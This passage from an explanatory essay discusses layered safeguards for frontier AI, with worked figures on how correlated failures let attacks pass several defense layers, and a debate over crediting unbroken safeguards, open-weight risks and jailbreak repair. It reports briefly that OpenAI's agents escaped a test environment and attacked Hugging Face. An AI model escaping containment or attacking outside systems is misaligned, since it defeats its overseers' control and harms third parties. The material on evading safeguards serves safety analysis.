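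The guidelines are based on the assumption that any one measure may fail. They combine training that discourages bad behaviour with containment and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). They don't cover deployment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), doubted that the plan would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

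### Three layers that each miss 10%

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The extra layers help less if they fail on the same attacks, which is also true of combining a probe with a text classifier.

Suppose a company has three layers of safeguards, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. But an attack that gets past one layer may also be likely to get past the next, perhaps because both were trained on similar examples. If attacks that get past the first layer have a 50% chance of getting past each later one, the share is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 250 out of 10,000 attacks instead of 10.

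An attacker making separate attempts would need about 690 for an even chance of success in the independent case, and about 27 in the second case. In the second case, the company would need eight layers to reduce the share of attacks that get through to 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they show why measuring each layer alone isn't enough. Testers also have to attack the complete system and record which attacks pass several layers.

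Layers that work in different ways should be less likely to fail together. A second classifier may miss the same disguised request as the first, but cutting a computer off from the internet works without recognising the request. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

### Whether to rely on it

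One position is that developers should give an unbroken empirical safeguard no weight when deciding on a high-stakes release. If a single successful attacker could cause a catastrophe, it is not enough that the average attacker fails. Qi and colleagues argue that where misuse could cause critical harm, failing to stop adversaries amounts to failing to prevent the harm. On this view, a developer should release a model only if it would be safe enough without the safeguard, or if the safeguard comes with a relevant proof.

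Anthropic replies that no advanced model resists every carefully designed prompt, so a company that had to withdraw a model after every isolated jailbreak could hardly release any. Giving safeguards no credit would also mean treating one that was broken in ten minutes like one that withstood thousands of hours of attack. This is a good reply when the company serves the model itself, but it doesn't justify publishing a dangerous model's weights, because a single break then can't be repaired. The case for strictness is weaker if it treats capability tests as certain, because they can also miss what a better attacker would achieve.

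Others value safeguards because they make misuse harder and slower. Most people who consider misusing a model have limited time and skill, and in the worked example a delay of 60 days prevented nine successes out of ten. Delay can also give governments and companies time to prepare. However, this assumes that every attacker has to break the safeguard themselves. Once someone has removed an open-weight model's safeguard and uploaded the altered copy, everyone else can use it without doing that work. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. A provider of a served model can keep misuse from becoming effortless by closing accounts and blocking jailbreaks as they spread.

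A third group accepts unbroken safeguards if the developer monitors and repairs them. This position requires predicting only that the developer will respond to a break before it leads to serious harm, not that the safeguard will last for years. Clymer and colleagues show how to make this argument in detail, and the repair of Fable 5 shows that a company can withdraw a model within hours and return it with a new defense.

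Critics can answer that relying on repair works only for breaks that somebody notices and harms that develop slowly. The developer also has to be willing to act. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a government order, and maintained that the bypass revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find too. It may have been right, but a company that loses money when its model is offline shouldn't be the only judge of how serious a break is. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* (2026), Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common standard for rating jailbreaks. Such a standard would make reliance on repair more credible if it specified, before a model's release, which breaks require the company to withdraw it.
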